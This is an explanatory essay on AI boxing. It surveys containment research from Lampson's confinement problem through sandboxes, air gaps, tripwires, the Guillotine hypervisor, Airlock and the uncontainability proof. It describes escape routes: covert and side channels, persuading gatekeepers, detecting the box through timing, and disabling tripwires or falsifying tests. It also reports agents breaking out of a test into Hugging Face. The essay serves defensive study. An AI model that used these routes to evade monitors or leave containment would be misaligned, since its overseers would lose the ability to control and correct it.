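# AI Boxing: Confining a Powerful AI System, and Whether Containment Has Been Underexplored

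## What does it mean to put an AI in a box?

AI boxing is the practice of running a powerful AI system inside a restricted environment, so that it can affect the outside world only in ways its operators allow. Researchers also call it containment or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms. The box is the whole set of barriers around one system, including software limits, locked rooms, and rules about who may talk to the system and what they may do afterwards.

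A box is meant to let developers run an AI model before they trust it. Suppose a laboratory has trained a model that answers questions well and behaves politely, but its developers cannot tell what its goals are by examining its internal workings. It may behave well under observation because it shares their goals, or because it has worked out that good behaviour will get it released. To find out which, they need to set it hard tasks and watch what it does, but running it could itself cause harm.

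Babcock and colleagues warn that during such a test, an unsafe system might falsify the results, mislead the researchers about its safety, hide dormant copies of itself in firmware (the low-level code built into hardware), or break into computers on the internet. They base this concern on the thesis of "basic AI drives", which holds that a system with almost any goal will tend to try to keep running, improve itself and gather resources, because doing so makes the goal easier to reach. They suggest that even if the thesis is wrong, designers can use it as a rough upper bound on how hard the problem could be.

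A leak can happen through machines or through people. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early debate took place, divides the problem into two questions: whether operators can keep the system from interacting with the world, and whether they can keep it from convincing them to let it out. Leaks through machines can happen through software flaws, forgotten network connections and signals that nobody knew the hardware could send. Leaks through people mainly involve the gatekeeper, who talks with the boxed AI and has the power to release it.

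Persuasion is only one way that people could compromise the box. Babcock and colleagues point out that an employee might free the system on purpose, for ideological reasons. Spies might undermine the box from outside, since a laboratory with a working prototype would attract them. A technician who knows nothing about the project might plug in the wrong device, not realizing that such a harmless-looking action could release the AI. Better software does little to prevent any of this, but it is still needed because staff training can't fix software flaws.

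### Limiting what an AI can do, or shaping what it wants

Boxing belongs to a family of methods called capability control, which make an AI safe by limiting what it can do. Alignment, by contrast, is the attempt to make an AI's goals match what its designers intended. Similarly, a bank can hire honest clerks or fit a time lock that limits when anyone can open the vault. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the same distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling the counterpart to capability control "motivation selection". Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, follow Bostrom in defining boxing as a capability control method that shapes an AI's environment to minimise its contact with the outside world.

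Capability control is attractive because it requires less knowledge. Developers can confine a model without first specifying human values or checking that the model has absorbed them. Effective barriers work whatever the system's goals are, but they don't change those goals. If a laboratory boxes a dangerous model for a year and then opens the box, it faces the same danger unless someone used the year to change the model or learn something about it.

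For that reason, researchers who have worked on containment mostly do not present it as a substitute for alignment. Babcock and colleagues pair it with two alignment projects: value learning, in which an AI learns what humans value and acts on it, and corrigibility, in which an AI helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist their efforts. They argue that an AI with both properties would need no box. But experience with software suggests that developers are very unlikely to get both right on the first attempt, so the box is meant to contain the AIs that result from failed attempts.

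The two approaches can also conflict. A system needs information about human preferences to learn human values, but the same information would help it manipulate people. Babcock and colleagues think there may be a set of data that is sufficient for value learning but not for manipulation, though they do not claim to have found one. They expect value learning to weaken any defence that depends on keeping the AI ignorant of human psychology.

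### The basic equipment

Much of the vocabulary comes from ordinary computer security. A sandbox is a software environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside can reach. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, with its own operating system, that runs on a real one. A hypervisor is the software layer that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart from each other and from the hardware.

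An air gap, the barrier most people think of first, is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world. Babcock and colleagues note that disconnecting a machine from the internet does not protect the tests that researchers run on it, the software that monitors it or the hardware underneath. A system behind an air gap could still corrupt the evidence its developers will use to decide whether to trust it.

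A side channel is an unintended route by which information enters or leaves a system. For example, a program can change how much electricity a computer draws by varying how hard the processor works, so anyone who can see the power readings could in principle receive a message from the program.

An oracle AI is one whose role is restricted to answering questions. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, describes a calculator as a narrow but superhuman oracle. The summary also shows that the border between capability control and alignment is not perfectly sharp, since designers could keep an oracle to its role with barriers that leave it no other way to act, with goals that make it content to answer questions, or with both.

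### Three things a box might be for

The most modest use of a box is as a temporary test chamber, as in the laboratory example above. Babcock and colleagues write that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety" and describe it as a tool for testing and developing systems with stronger safety properties. The box has to hold only while the researchers do their work, and they need not act on anything the system recommends. However, they must eventually decide whether the system is safe to release, and they will release an unsafe one if it deceives them.

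A much more ambitious plan is to keep an oracle in the box permanently, with no intention of ever releasing it. Operators ask it questions about subjects such as medicine or engineering and use the answers. This box has to hold for as long as the system runs, and every useful answer changes something outside. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) studied this arrangement at length and found that even such a narrow form of AI is considerably difficult to control. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, lists some of the difficulties. People remain vulnerable to traps and to social engineering (getting past a safeguard by deceiving or persuading the people who operate it), and they may come to depend on the oracle. The paper nevertheless rates oracles as "strictly safer than general AIs", since operators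 can add further precautions to the basic restriction. Bostrom adds that an oracle with the wrong goals might still be useful, and that people might misuse one that works as intended.

A box can also be one layer of protection among several. In this case, the developers have already tried to align the model and set up monitoring, and they box it in case those measures fail. Security engineers call this layered approach defence in depth. A layer can be worth having even if a capable system could eventually get through it. Babcock and colleagues would combine different kinds of barriers with intrusion detection, so that an attempt to break one barrier alerts the developers while others still stand. They would also use the box to protect tripwires, which are monitors that shut a system down when they detect suspicious behaviour. An AI with full control of its own hardware could disable its tripwires,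 but internal barriers could prevent that or even keep the AI from learning which tripwires exist.

Later disputes about boxing often depend on which of these uses the speaker has in mind. One argument is that no box could hold a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) forever. If that is right, it nearly rules out the permanent oracle. It matters much less to a laboratory that wants to examine a roughly human-level model for a few weeks, or to one that would benefit from an extra hour's warning.

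### From leaky programs to superintelligence

The technical problem is older than the worry about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it does not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of constraining such a program the confinement problem. Some of the leaks he listed are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the owner can open later. Less obviously, the program can encode a few bits in the amount charged if the owner receives a copy of the bill. It can also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, so that another program on the same machine can read a message in the system's changing speed. Lampson called this last kind of route a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information.

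Lampson proposed that a confined program could be kept from leaking anything by never letting it call another program. He rejected this rule as impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can carry a signal. His alternative was to have a trusted supervisor control what the program feeds into each channel or, more simply, to accept some leakage and limit its rate. AI boxing faces the same problem and the same compromise. However, Lampson's program was written by an owner who was waiting outside to collect the data, while a boxed AI might have no one waiting and would then have to devise the leak itself and find someone to receive it.

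*Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), a book about nanotechnology, applied confinement to dangerous objects. Drexler worried about replicators, microscopic machines that copy themselves. He imagined a "sealed assembler lab" the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a human hair inside layers of sensors, a diamond shell and a demolition charge. Information could come out, and any breach would incinerate the contents. Such labs, Drexler wrote, "protect the outside from their contents", which fairly describes the purpose of an AI box. But he thought simple replicators would be easy to contain partly because they would have no intelligence and no design for escape, and people boxing an advanced AI cannot count on either condition.

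The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, read Drexler as proposing that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and use their results safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Over years of thinking, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" that happened to bring about its release. The argument applies most strongly to an oracle, because it depends on masters who act on the advice. Vinge also expected that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would make it clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and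 that competition would favour those rivals.

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, shifted attention from the security of the box itself to the people who could let the AI out. In response to a proposal to keep an AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers, he wrote that "humans are not secure". He tried to support this claim with two role-played conversations that year. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, raised a dilemma about information, since a box that lets nothing out is useless to anyone outside it.

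Two papers in 2012 brought these arguments closer to being a research topic. Armstrong and colleagues examined and criticised each of the available methods for controlling an oracle. Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the Singularity* defined the AI confinement problem in computer science terms. According to Babcock and colleagues, it also graded levels of communication by how much information they share, proposed a class of safe questions, and analysed possible attacks, including social engineering. In 2014, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* placed boxing within a general scheme of control methods and brought the discussion to a far larger audience.

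Most of this work after Lampson is argument about hypothetical machines, with much less engineering. As late as 2017, Babcock and colleagues knew of essentially no research on how to stop a general AI from tampering with data and hacking its way to the internet, though they were hopeful about cybersecurity tools. Some people suspect that this gap is a mistake. In February 2025, Oliver Kuperman asked on LessWrong why containment was not the primary AI safety strategy.

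Defenders of boxing claim that containment is as promising as rival approaches to AI safety, including alignment, and so deserves comparable effort. They also claim that researchers have neglected it because setting permissions and locking doors is less intellectually interesting than developing a theory of machine goals. Either claim could be true without the other. Researchers might neglect containment out of boredom and still be right that it would fail, or containment might be promising and already receive plenty of work from security engineers who call it something else.

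## How would a strong box be built?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can handle most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out what a container for such a system would have to do and assesses how close the tools available at the time came to doing it.

### Why an AI with a harmless goal might leave

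Babcock and colleagues imagine a system as capable as one of the smartest humans, whose only objective is a high score in the video game Super Mario Brothers. They do not assume that it is hostile. The system begins by learning to run and jump. To get the best possible score, it then explores everything else the game does in response to its moves, including effects that the game's programmers would call bugs. Nothing marks these effects as off limits, so the system treats them as part of its world, as we do electricity.

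Human players have already used bugs in Mario games to skip levels and even to make the console run their own code. An AI that did the same could raise its score to 2^31 − 1 (about 2.1 billion), the largest number that fits in the game's score field. It might stop there, but some research software copies the score into a larger field before passing it to the AI. In that case, an AI that gains access to the computer running the game may be able to score higher still. By then it has left two restricted environments and greatly raised its score each time. It is now running code on a real server, from which it might discover the internet and, as Babcock and colleagues put it, "other games of Mario suffering from low scores".

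This is a thought experiment about a system far more capable than any game-playing AI of 2016. The system escapes only if a higher reward lies further out and it is good enough at finding flaws to reach that reward. It doesn't need to feel resentment or want to be free. Babcock and colleagues similarly expect that any capable system that knows it is being tested will tend to try to pass, even if it lacks the property the examiners are looking for. Controlling the test environment would help it do so.

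### Six requirements

Babcock and colleagues start from the ideal that developers should be able to describe everything the AI program does as a series of steps. Each step takes a known input, produces an output that depends only on that input, and has no other effects. The container has to prevent departures from this ideal, which leads to six requirements.

1. It should prevent unintended channels. Developers can predict what an AI might do only if they know everything it interacts with. The internet is the obvious case, but radio interference, deleted files that remain on a disk and information left over from an earlier test count as well.
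2. It should protect logs and debugging information. When a programmer pauses the AI to inspect it, the screen should show the computation that really took place. Otherwise the developers are judging the AI on evidence that it may have written itself.
3. It should support reliable checks, including tripwires that the AI can neither remove nor study, since a system that knew exactly what set one off could avoid doing that.
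4. It should make runs reproducible. If the AI does something odd, developers need to add instruments, run it again on the same inputs and see the same behaviour. Any randomness must therefore come from a recorded seed, the starting number from which a program generates its random choices.
5. It should allow a secure reset. After a test, developers must be able to return the hardware to a clean state, so the AI should never have the kind of access that would let it rewrite firmware. Wiping the disks would not remove anything it had hidden there.
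6. It should keep tests apart. Experiments that share hardware should have no way to pass information to each other, because their results would no longer be independent.

Most of these six requirements protect the experiment more than the outside world. No available software met all of them in 2016, but Babcock and colleagues believed that developers could build software that did, using existing techniques, some monitoring and a few new components.

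The 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues also describe technical tripwires, which respond to how a program runs (for instance, to code executing where it shouldn't), and semantic tripwires, which respond to the content of the AI's thoughts, such as a plan to deceive its developers. Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to design semantic tripwires, because nobody knew what algorithms a future AGI would use. OpenAI now has something close to one. After its agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company expanded a system that searches models' written reasoning for signs of deception, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Babcock and colleagues also warned that developers may ignore or switch off a tripwire that gives too many false alarms. Under OpenAI's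 new rule, staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### The layers, from the inside out

No single barrier meets all six requirements, so a strong box combines several, an approach called defence in depth. Babcock and colleagues nest the barriers so that the AI must break through the inner ones before it can reach the outer ones. They also use different kinds of barrier, because two similar sandboxes are likely to have similar weaknesses.

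The innermost barrier is the programming language. In principle, a program that contains no instruction for opening a network connection can't open one, however clever it is. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Haskell strengthen this guarantee by ruling out a common class of errors in which a program corrupts its own memory. In a language that permits such errors, an AI made of several components might be able to run new code by "thinking certain thoughts", if those thoughts triggered a flaw in its software. But programs written in safe languages usually rely on libraries written in unsafe ones, as the popular machine-learning tools of 2017 did. No language can rule out hardware faults either.

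The next kind of box is an operating-system sandbox. Before risky code starts, developers declare which files and services it will need, and the operating system blocks access to everything else. The confined code still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other program on the machine, so a single kernel flaw can defeat the sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for AI coding agents on Apple computers, puts Linux containers in the same class because they also share a kernel.

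A virtual machine gives the confined code its own kernel, so a flaw in the inner operating system is no longer enough to get out. The hypervisor can also limit network traffic and block low-level operations such as rewriting firmware. But hypervisors have flaws too. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major virtualization and sandboxing product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability within the previous two years, and new ones kept appearing at a rate that suggested many more. They thought people could probably find and fix the flaws that are easy for humans to spot, but saw no reason to expect any of these products to hold a smarter-than-human system.

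AI systems are also harder to confine with these tools than ordinary programs are. Models rely heavily on graphics processors (GPUs), whose driver software is complicated and needs low-level access to the hardware. Large models run on many connected machines, while the sandboxing tools of 2017 were designed for a single machine. Babcock and colleagues expected developers to connect the machines to each other but not to the internet, and to run a privileged enforcer beside the untrusted AI process on each machine. Designers also cannot count on hiding the box from the AI. *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025) proves that no hypervisor can behave exactly like real hardware while adding no delay, and extends the result to sandboxes and containers. A system that could measure time precisely enough might therefore detect that it was in a box.

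The air gap is a safeguard outside the software. Cutting the network connection makes the box stronger, but most of the six requirements concern what happens on the AI's side of the gap.

| Requirement | What an air gap contributes |
|---|---|
| No unintended channels | Removes the internet, but not radio emissions or data left on a disk |
| Trustworthy logs | Nothing, since the AI and its logs are on the same side |
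| Reliable checks and tripwires | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Reproducibility | Nothing; a disconnected machine can still behave differently on each run |
| Secure reset | Nothing; the AI may still be able to alter firmware |
| Isolation between tests | Helps only if each test has its own disconnected machine |

Air gaps are also hard to maintain because they get in the way of ordinary work, and developers may create a connection to solve a technical problem without thinking of it as a breach. A partial gap can be misleading. The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 incident had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared services that were connected to the internet.

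Shielding protects against side channels such as radio emissions, which a metal enclosure keeps from reaching a receiver. In 2016 such equipment was mainly military. Power, cooling air and people still have to pass through the walls, so each opening needs its own protection, as does any wire meant to carry data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every information-carrying wire that leaves a data centre, with a gateway to erase signals hidden in timing or analogue variations. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), covers how to add protection to existing buildings. It is intended for treaties, under which inspectors would need to know that a data centre's owner was not using AI chips for forbidden work. An engineer trying to contain an AI would have to close many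 of the same routes.

The outermost layer is a physical cut-off, such as a power switch or a device that disconnects the cables. It works whatever the software is doing, but somebody has to use it in time, and it can't retrieve data that has already left. Babcock and colleagues think people take too much comfort from the off switch, because an AI that understood its situation could plan around it. Shutting everything off also gets harder as the number of machines grows. OpenAI is developing tools that would let staff halt every evaluation of a given type across the company at once.

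Adding more layers of sandboxing does not protect against attacks through the AI's intended outputs, which pass through every layer on their way to a person or to the program that displays them. Babcock and colleagues consider these routes more critical to defend than the others, because an AI that gained control through its outputs would not have to break the layers one at a time.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

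Every barrier burdens developers, and Babcock and colleagues sort containment by how large that burden is. Light containment, which includes sandboxes, firewalls, ordinary virtual machines and an off switch within easy reach, is about as burdensome as adopting a new software library. In 2016 they thought that researchers still far from human-level AI needed no more than this and probably wouldn't accept more. Light containment would still help those researchers if a system turned out much more capable than expected, because it might hold the system until they noticed.

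Medium containment noticeably slows the AI or makes it harder to develop, but keeps costs within the same order of magnitude. The 2017 guidelines list specialised hardware, software that imitates the processor instruction by instruction, and live supervision by people outside the team, with regular drills to test them. Developers might also stop the AI from carrying knowledge about its researchers between runs. Babcock and colleagues think responsible teams would accept medium containment once they knew the AI was close to human level.

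Heavy containment severely limits what the AI can do or how easily anyone can study it. Developers might let it answer only a few yes-or-no questions, run it entirely on encrypted data, or put its data centre somewhere very hard to reach. Cohen and colleagues' proposed sealed room, which shuts a human operator in with the computer, is another example. Such measures can offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but a company would fall behind if it adopted them and its competitors did not.

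Before 2016, research on containing AGI had concentrated on heavy measures because writers assumed that the AGI would be superintelligent. Babcock and colleagues call that focus sensible, but it offered little to developers who wouldn't accept such burdensome measures. They also point out that a measure can change category. A reliable tool that doesn't work with researchers' usual software counts as medium until someone fixes the incompatibility. Ordinary engineering can therefore make developers more willing to use a barrier without making it any stronger.

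That matters because people decline even light containment. *SideKernel* reports, on evidence it calls anecdotal, that most users of AI coding agents run no sandbox, even though many are available. The 2017 guidelines also warn that a researcher who has adopted a container may put up with its restrictions for a while, then disable something essential to get around one of them.

### Guillotine: changing the hardware

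The sandboxes and virtual machines in these proposals were designed for ordinary software. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) explores how to design a hypervisor, and the chips beneath it, to hold a malicious AI. It considers a fully trained model in use, which may study its box to learn how to escape. It also aims to stop such a model from improving itself without limit.

An ordinary hypervisor shares a processor with the programs it supervises. To run faster, the processor caches recent data and keeps records of how programs have tended to behave. These caches and records can hold traces of both the hypervisor and the confined program. Memory protections stop the program from reading the hypervisor's memory directly, but the shared traces can still leak information about it. Mickens and colleagues consider this unacceptable because the leak might reveal details of the box.

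The proposed design puts two sets of processor cores on the same machine. Model cores run only the model, hypervisor cores run only the hypervisor, and each set has its own memory. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its contents, advance it one instruction at a time, clear hidden traces or switch it off. A model core has no wiring that would let it do any of this to a hypervisor core. The hypervisor can also lock the model's memory so that no new executable code can enter it, which is meant to prevent the model from rewriting itself.

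The model can't operate any device directly, including network cards, disks and GPUs. It places a request in a small area of shared memory, and a hypervisor core examines the request and carries it out if it is acceptable. The hypervisor limits how often requests can arrive so the model can't overwhelm it. The hypervisor is also simpler than usual in some ways because it doesn't have to divide a processor among several guests. Mickens and colleagues want its code to be simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that it meets its specification.

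If these barriers fail, Guillotine has physical ones. It has six levels of isolation. At the "standard" level, the model works normally under supervision, and on "probation" it has fewer inputs and outputs or more logging. The "severed" level cuts off all its channels but leaves its cores running so operators can examine it. At "offline", the machines power down and switches disconnect the network and power cables. "Decapitation" damages the cables, so someone has to replace them before the model can run again, and "immolation" destroys the equipment by fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse.

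Seven administrators control these levels. Five must agree before the system moves to a looser level, but three are enough to tighten it. An AI would therefore have to persuade five people to release it. It would also need five to block a tightening, because with only four on its side the other three could still act. The drawback is that three mistaken or manipulated administrators could shut down a model that was doing nothing wrong. The hypervisor can tighten the isolation by itself but never loosen it. It also exchanges regular signals with the administrators' console, and if the signals stop in either direction, the system goes offline.

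Mickens and colleagues add a legal layer, which they call the policy hypervisor. Governments would require dangerous models to run on approved hardware and send inspectors to check it in person. The inspectors would look, among other things, for new equipment that a model had persuaded a technician to install. Companies that complied could receive some protection from liability. Soon after the design appeared, the security specialist Bruce Schneier drew attention to it in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (2025), describing its basic idea as a response to AI safety policies that lack robust technical means of enforcement.

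Guillotine is a proposal, and Mickens and colleagues report no chip, working hypervisor or measurements. Two gaps look especially important. The first is that the design depends on a detector to decide when a model is misbehaving, but Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box and only sketch what it might be. Guillotine offers the detector a full view of the model's internal state and could act quickly on a correct verdict, but reaching that verdict is the harder problem. The second gap is speed, because GPUs do most of the computation when a model runs and every request to a GPU has to go through a hypervisor core. Mickens and colleagues accept that this kind of system would cost more to operate, but nobody knows whether it would count as medium or heavy containment.

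### How much of this exists in 2026

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, November 2026) describes a working prototype for confining AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. The system gives each agent two virtual machines. The agent works in one, and a supervisor in the other handles every file it opens and every network connection it makes. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and access keys, gives the agent only fakes, and records the agent's activity in a ledger on a separate service. Special processor features isolate the two virtual machines from each other and from the host computer. An agent that took complete control of its own virtual machine would still be subject to the supervisor's rules.

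Average completion time across twelve tasks rose modestly, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds (7%), and to 95.0 seconds with the ledger switched on. The agent spent most of that time waiting for its AI model to respond, so the averages hide some larger slowdowns. For example, large transfers between the two virtual machines ran at less than half the normal speed. Abdollahi and colleagues took these measurements on a development board that imitates the necessary processor features in software, since no commercial chip offered them at the time.

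Airlock leaves open some of the routes that Guillotine would close. The agent and supervisor share a chip, and Abdollahi and colleagues say some side channels remain. They also exclude physical attacks and the misuse of outside services that the agent has permission to use. The model ran on OpenAI's servers, which the agent reached over the network, so the box held the agent's tools and files but not the model. Of the six requirements from 2016, Airlock does most for trustworthy logs. It does not provide reproducibility, and the agent did the same task in different ways on different runs.

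Other work is at an earlier stage or less ambitious. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) describes six constraints that check each of an agent's operations before and after it happens, but leaves prototypes and adversarial testing to future work. After a serious failure, OpenAI is rebuilding its research systems with virtual machines for high-risk code, two independent layers of network isolation, and decoys that act as tripwires. It assumes that an attacker or an AI may take over any individual machine. This is largely the layered design of 2016. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt whether better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

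The strongest physical designs come from people who want to keep spies out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of rules for data centres that could withstand the world's most capable intelligence agencies, in an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The network has no outside connections, and the rooms that house it have radio shielding, filtered power, double-door entrances and no wireless devices. Inside the network, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and their weights (the numbers that training produces). Only tested and digitally signed code may run in the enclaves, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other protection fails. AI models write and run research code in separate confined environments outside the enclaves.

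Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. They start with buildings and chips because those take years to change, and they report that current AI chips still fall short. Other institutions are working on parts of the problem. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities for running trained models, with devices called data diodes that let information travel in only one direction. RAND says these facilities could be built today with proven technology, but it still recommends detailed design and prototyping. Users would have to accept major drawbacks, namely limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. In July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson produced a first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* for the US standards agency NIST. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's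 summary, quotes the draft as calling for several layers of security and only "sometimes" for an air gap.

Security measures that stop thieves from stealing a model's weights would also make it harder for the model to send them out. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat and expect the defences to overlap substantially, although their first draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned models. But preventing theft and containing the model conflict in one respect. To prevent theft, Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can stop the host computer from reading their memory, while Mickens and colleagues want a supervisor that can read everything the model is doing. A data centre that met the security standard would still need some trusted component that could see inside the chip before it could serve as the kind of box that Guillotine describes.

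## Can a box be proved secure?

Engineers usually gain confidence in a barrier by attacking it, fixing the flaws they find and attacking it again. This tells them little about flaws that only a smarter attacker would notice. A mathematical proof could cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of. But Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because of limits on what any computer can calculate. A journal published a version of the paper in 2021, and people often cite it as proof that boxing can't work.

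### From halting to harm

The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever on a given input. Running the program doesn't settle this, because one that has run for a year might still finish tomorrow. In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure gives the right answer for every program and input.

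Suppose somebody had written a perfect halting checker. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. Either way the checker is wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues define a similar task, the harming problem. Let R be the AI's program and D its input, which for a superintelligence could be as complex as the state of the world. A function Harm(R, D) must return "true" if running R on D will harm humans and "false" otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks every program that Harm flags and lets every other program run. They call a machine containable only if a control strategy of this kind exists. Their proof that Harm is impossible works by contradiction:

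1. Suppose that Harm always finishes and always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. T can't hurt anyone while it runs in isolation, so HaltHarm causes harm exactly when T halts.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. "True" means that T halts, and "false" means that T runs forever.
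5. This method would solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. Harm therefore can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it can simulate any other program, that its input can be arbitrarily complex, and that its programming language includes at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that nobody can compute whether the superintelligence will cause harm.

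### What the theorem leaves open

The proof that Harm can't exist is sound, but Control is closer to a screening test than to a box. It reads a program, predicts the consequences and decides whether to let the program run, whereas a locked room or a missing network cable restricts a program without predicting what it will do. The proof even relies on a working box, since step 3 assumes that T can't hurt anyone while it is isolated. Alfonseca and colleagues can assume this because T is an abstract machine with no physical parts, whereas a real computer gives off heat and radio waves. But the difficulty of isolating a real computer comes from physics and engineering, not from the halting problem. The proof also assumes that the AI has a harmful operation available, which is odd in an argument about boxing because a box is meant to remove such operations.

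Even as a result about judges, the theorem rules out only a procedure that always finishes, is always right and handles every possible program. Developers can drop the last requirement and try to prove one particular program safe. The paper's own example of a hard case is the "busy beaver", a very simple program that writes as many symbols as it can before halting. No general procedure can identify all busy beavers, but particular cases can be settled. In 2016 researchers still could not analyze about 40 programs with five internal states. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof.

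Developers could also refuse to run any program that nobody has proved safe. This rule would reject some harmless programs, including any version of HaltHarm whose T runs forever but can't be proved to. That is a failure under the paper's definition, which requires Control to let every harmless program run, though an operator worried about catastrophe would probably accept it. But the rule would be of little use if people couldn't prove any powerful AI safe.

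Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted kinds of programs and inputs, such as train scheduling. But they expect people to want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and climate change, where the input is the world itself, and they think the restrictions needed for verification would make it useless for those problems. I think this would be their better argument if they gave evidence for it, but it is a forecast about usefulness and doesn't follow from the theorem.

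They also concede that people run billions of programs without any guarantee of safety and are right to feel confident in practice. They don't think it is obvious that this confidence would extend to a superintelligence, and they accept that computability theory can't answer that question.

A barrier can also work without predicting harm. If the board software rejects illegal moves, we can predict that a chess program won't move a rook diagonally, even if it plays better than every human and we can't predict which moves it will make. The software can reject a move without modeling why the program chose it or what would follow from it.

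### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues more broadly that people can't fully control advanced AI by any method, and uncontainability is one part of that thesis. He notes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues succeeds "only for arbitrary programs". He also grants that safety researchers are right, in theory, that they can design an AI with the safety properties they want and don't have to deal with an arbitrary one.

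Yampolskiy replies that in practice they probably won't get the chance. A leading machine-learning conference drew more than 10,000 people at the time, while a safety workshop there might draw 100. He infers that about 1% of researchers are explicitly concerned with safety. If they are ten times as productive as their colleagues, they have roughly a 9% chance of building the first general AI. That leaves about a 91% chance that the world will have to deal with an "arbitrary AI" that nobody designed to be safe.

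The head count is a crude measure, but the bigger problem is that "arbitrary" means different things in the theorem and the forecast. In the theorem, it means that a single procedure has to handle every possible program, whereas in the forecast it means that the builders of one program didn't care much about safety. Such a program might be very hard to verify, as today's large neural networks are, but the theorem doesn't show that verifying it is impossible or rule out somebody else putting a barrier around it.

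Yampolskiy also offers a proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable. Anyone who could accurately predict all its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. At most, this rules out predicting exactly what the system will choose, and it may still be possible to predict what the system can't do, as with the rook.

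The rest of his case against containment draws mainly on the opinions of earlier writers and on the general rule that every security system eventually fails. He adds that where human extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". That is a strong objection to a permanent box, but a laboratory running a month-long test would still gain a lot from halving the chance of escape.

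### Running an AI under encryption

In 2010 Paul Christiano, who later became a prominent alignment researcher, proposed a mathematical barrier based on fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without being able to read the data or the result. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes the method, which the cryptographer Craig Gentry had developed shortly before. Customers would usually use it to keep their data private while somebody else's computer processes it. In Christiano's proposal, the encryption would instead protect the computer, and the world beyond it, from the data.

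In this scheme, the operators encrypt the AI's program and everything it reads, and its output is also encrypted. They keep the secret key away from the machine, which does arithmetic on numbers that look random to anyone without the key. If the AI could make the machine behave detectably differently, for instance by sending a radio signal, an observer could tell the encrypted AI apart from an encrypted harmless program, which the encryption is supposed to prevent. So if the encryption is sound and the key is safe, the running AI has no detectable effect on its surroundings. Operators don't have to find every side channel, and a more intelligent AI has no advantage unless it can break the encryption.

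The operators must decrypt an answer to read it, and encryption does not stop them from believing whatever the AI chose to put there. Christiano therefore wanted to decrypt as little as possible. The operators would ask the boxed AI to write a new AI that could pass an automatic test of friendliness. They would then destroy the original, run the test under encryption and decrypt a single bit, pass or fail. Only if the new AI passed would they run it, still encrypted, and decrypt what it wrote.

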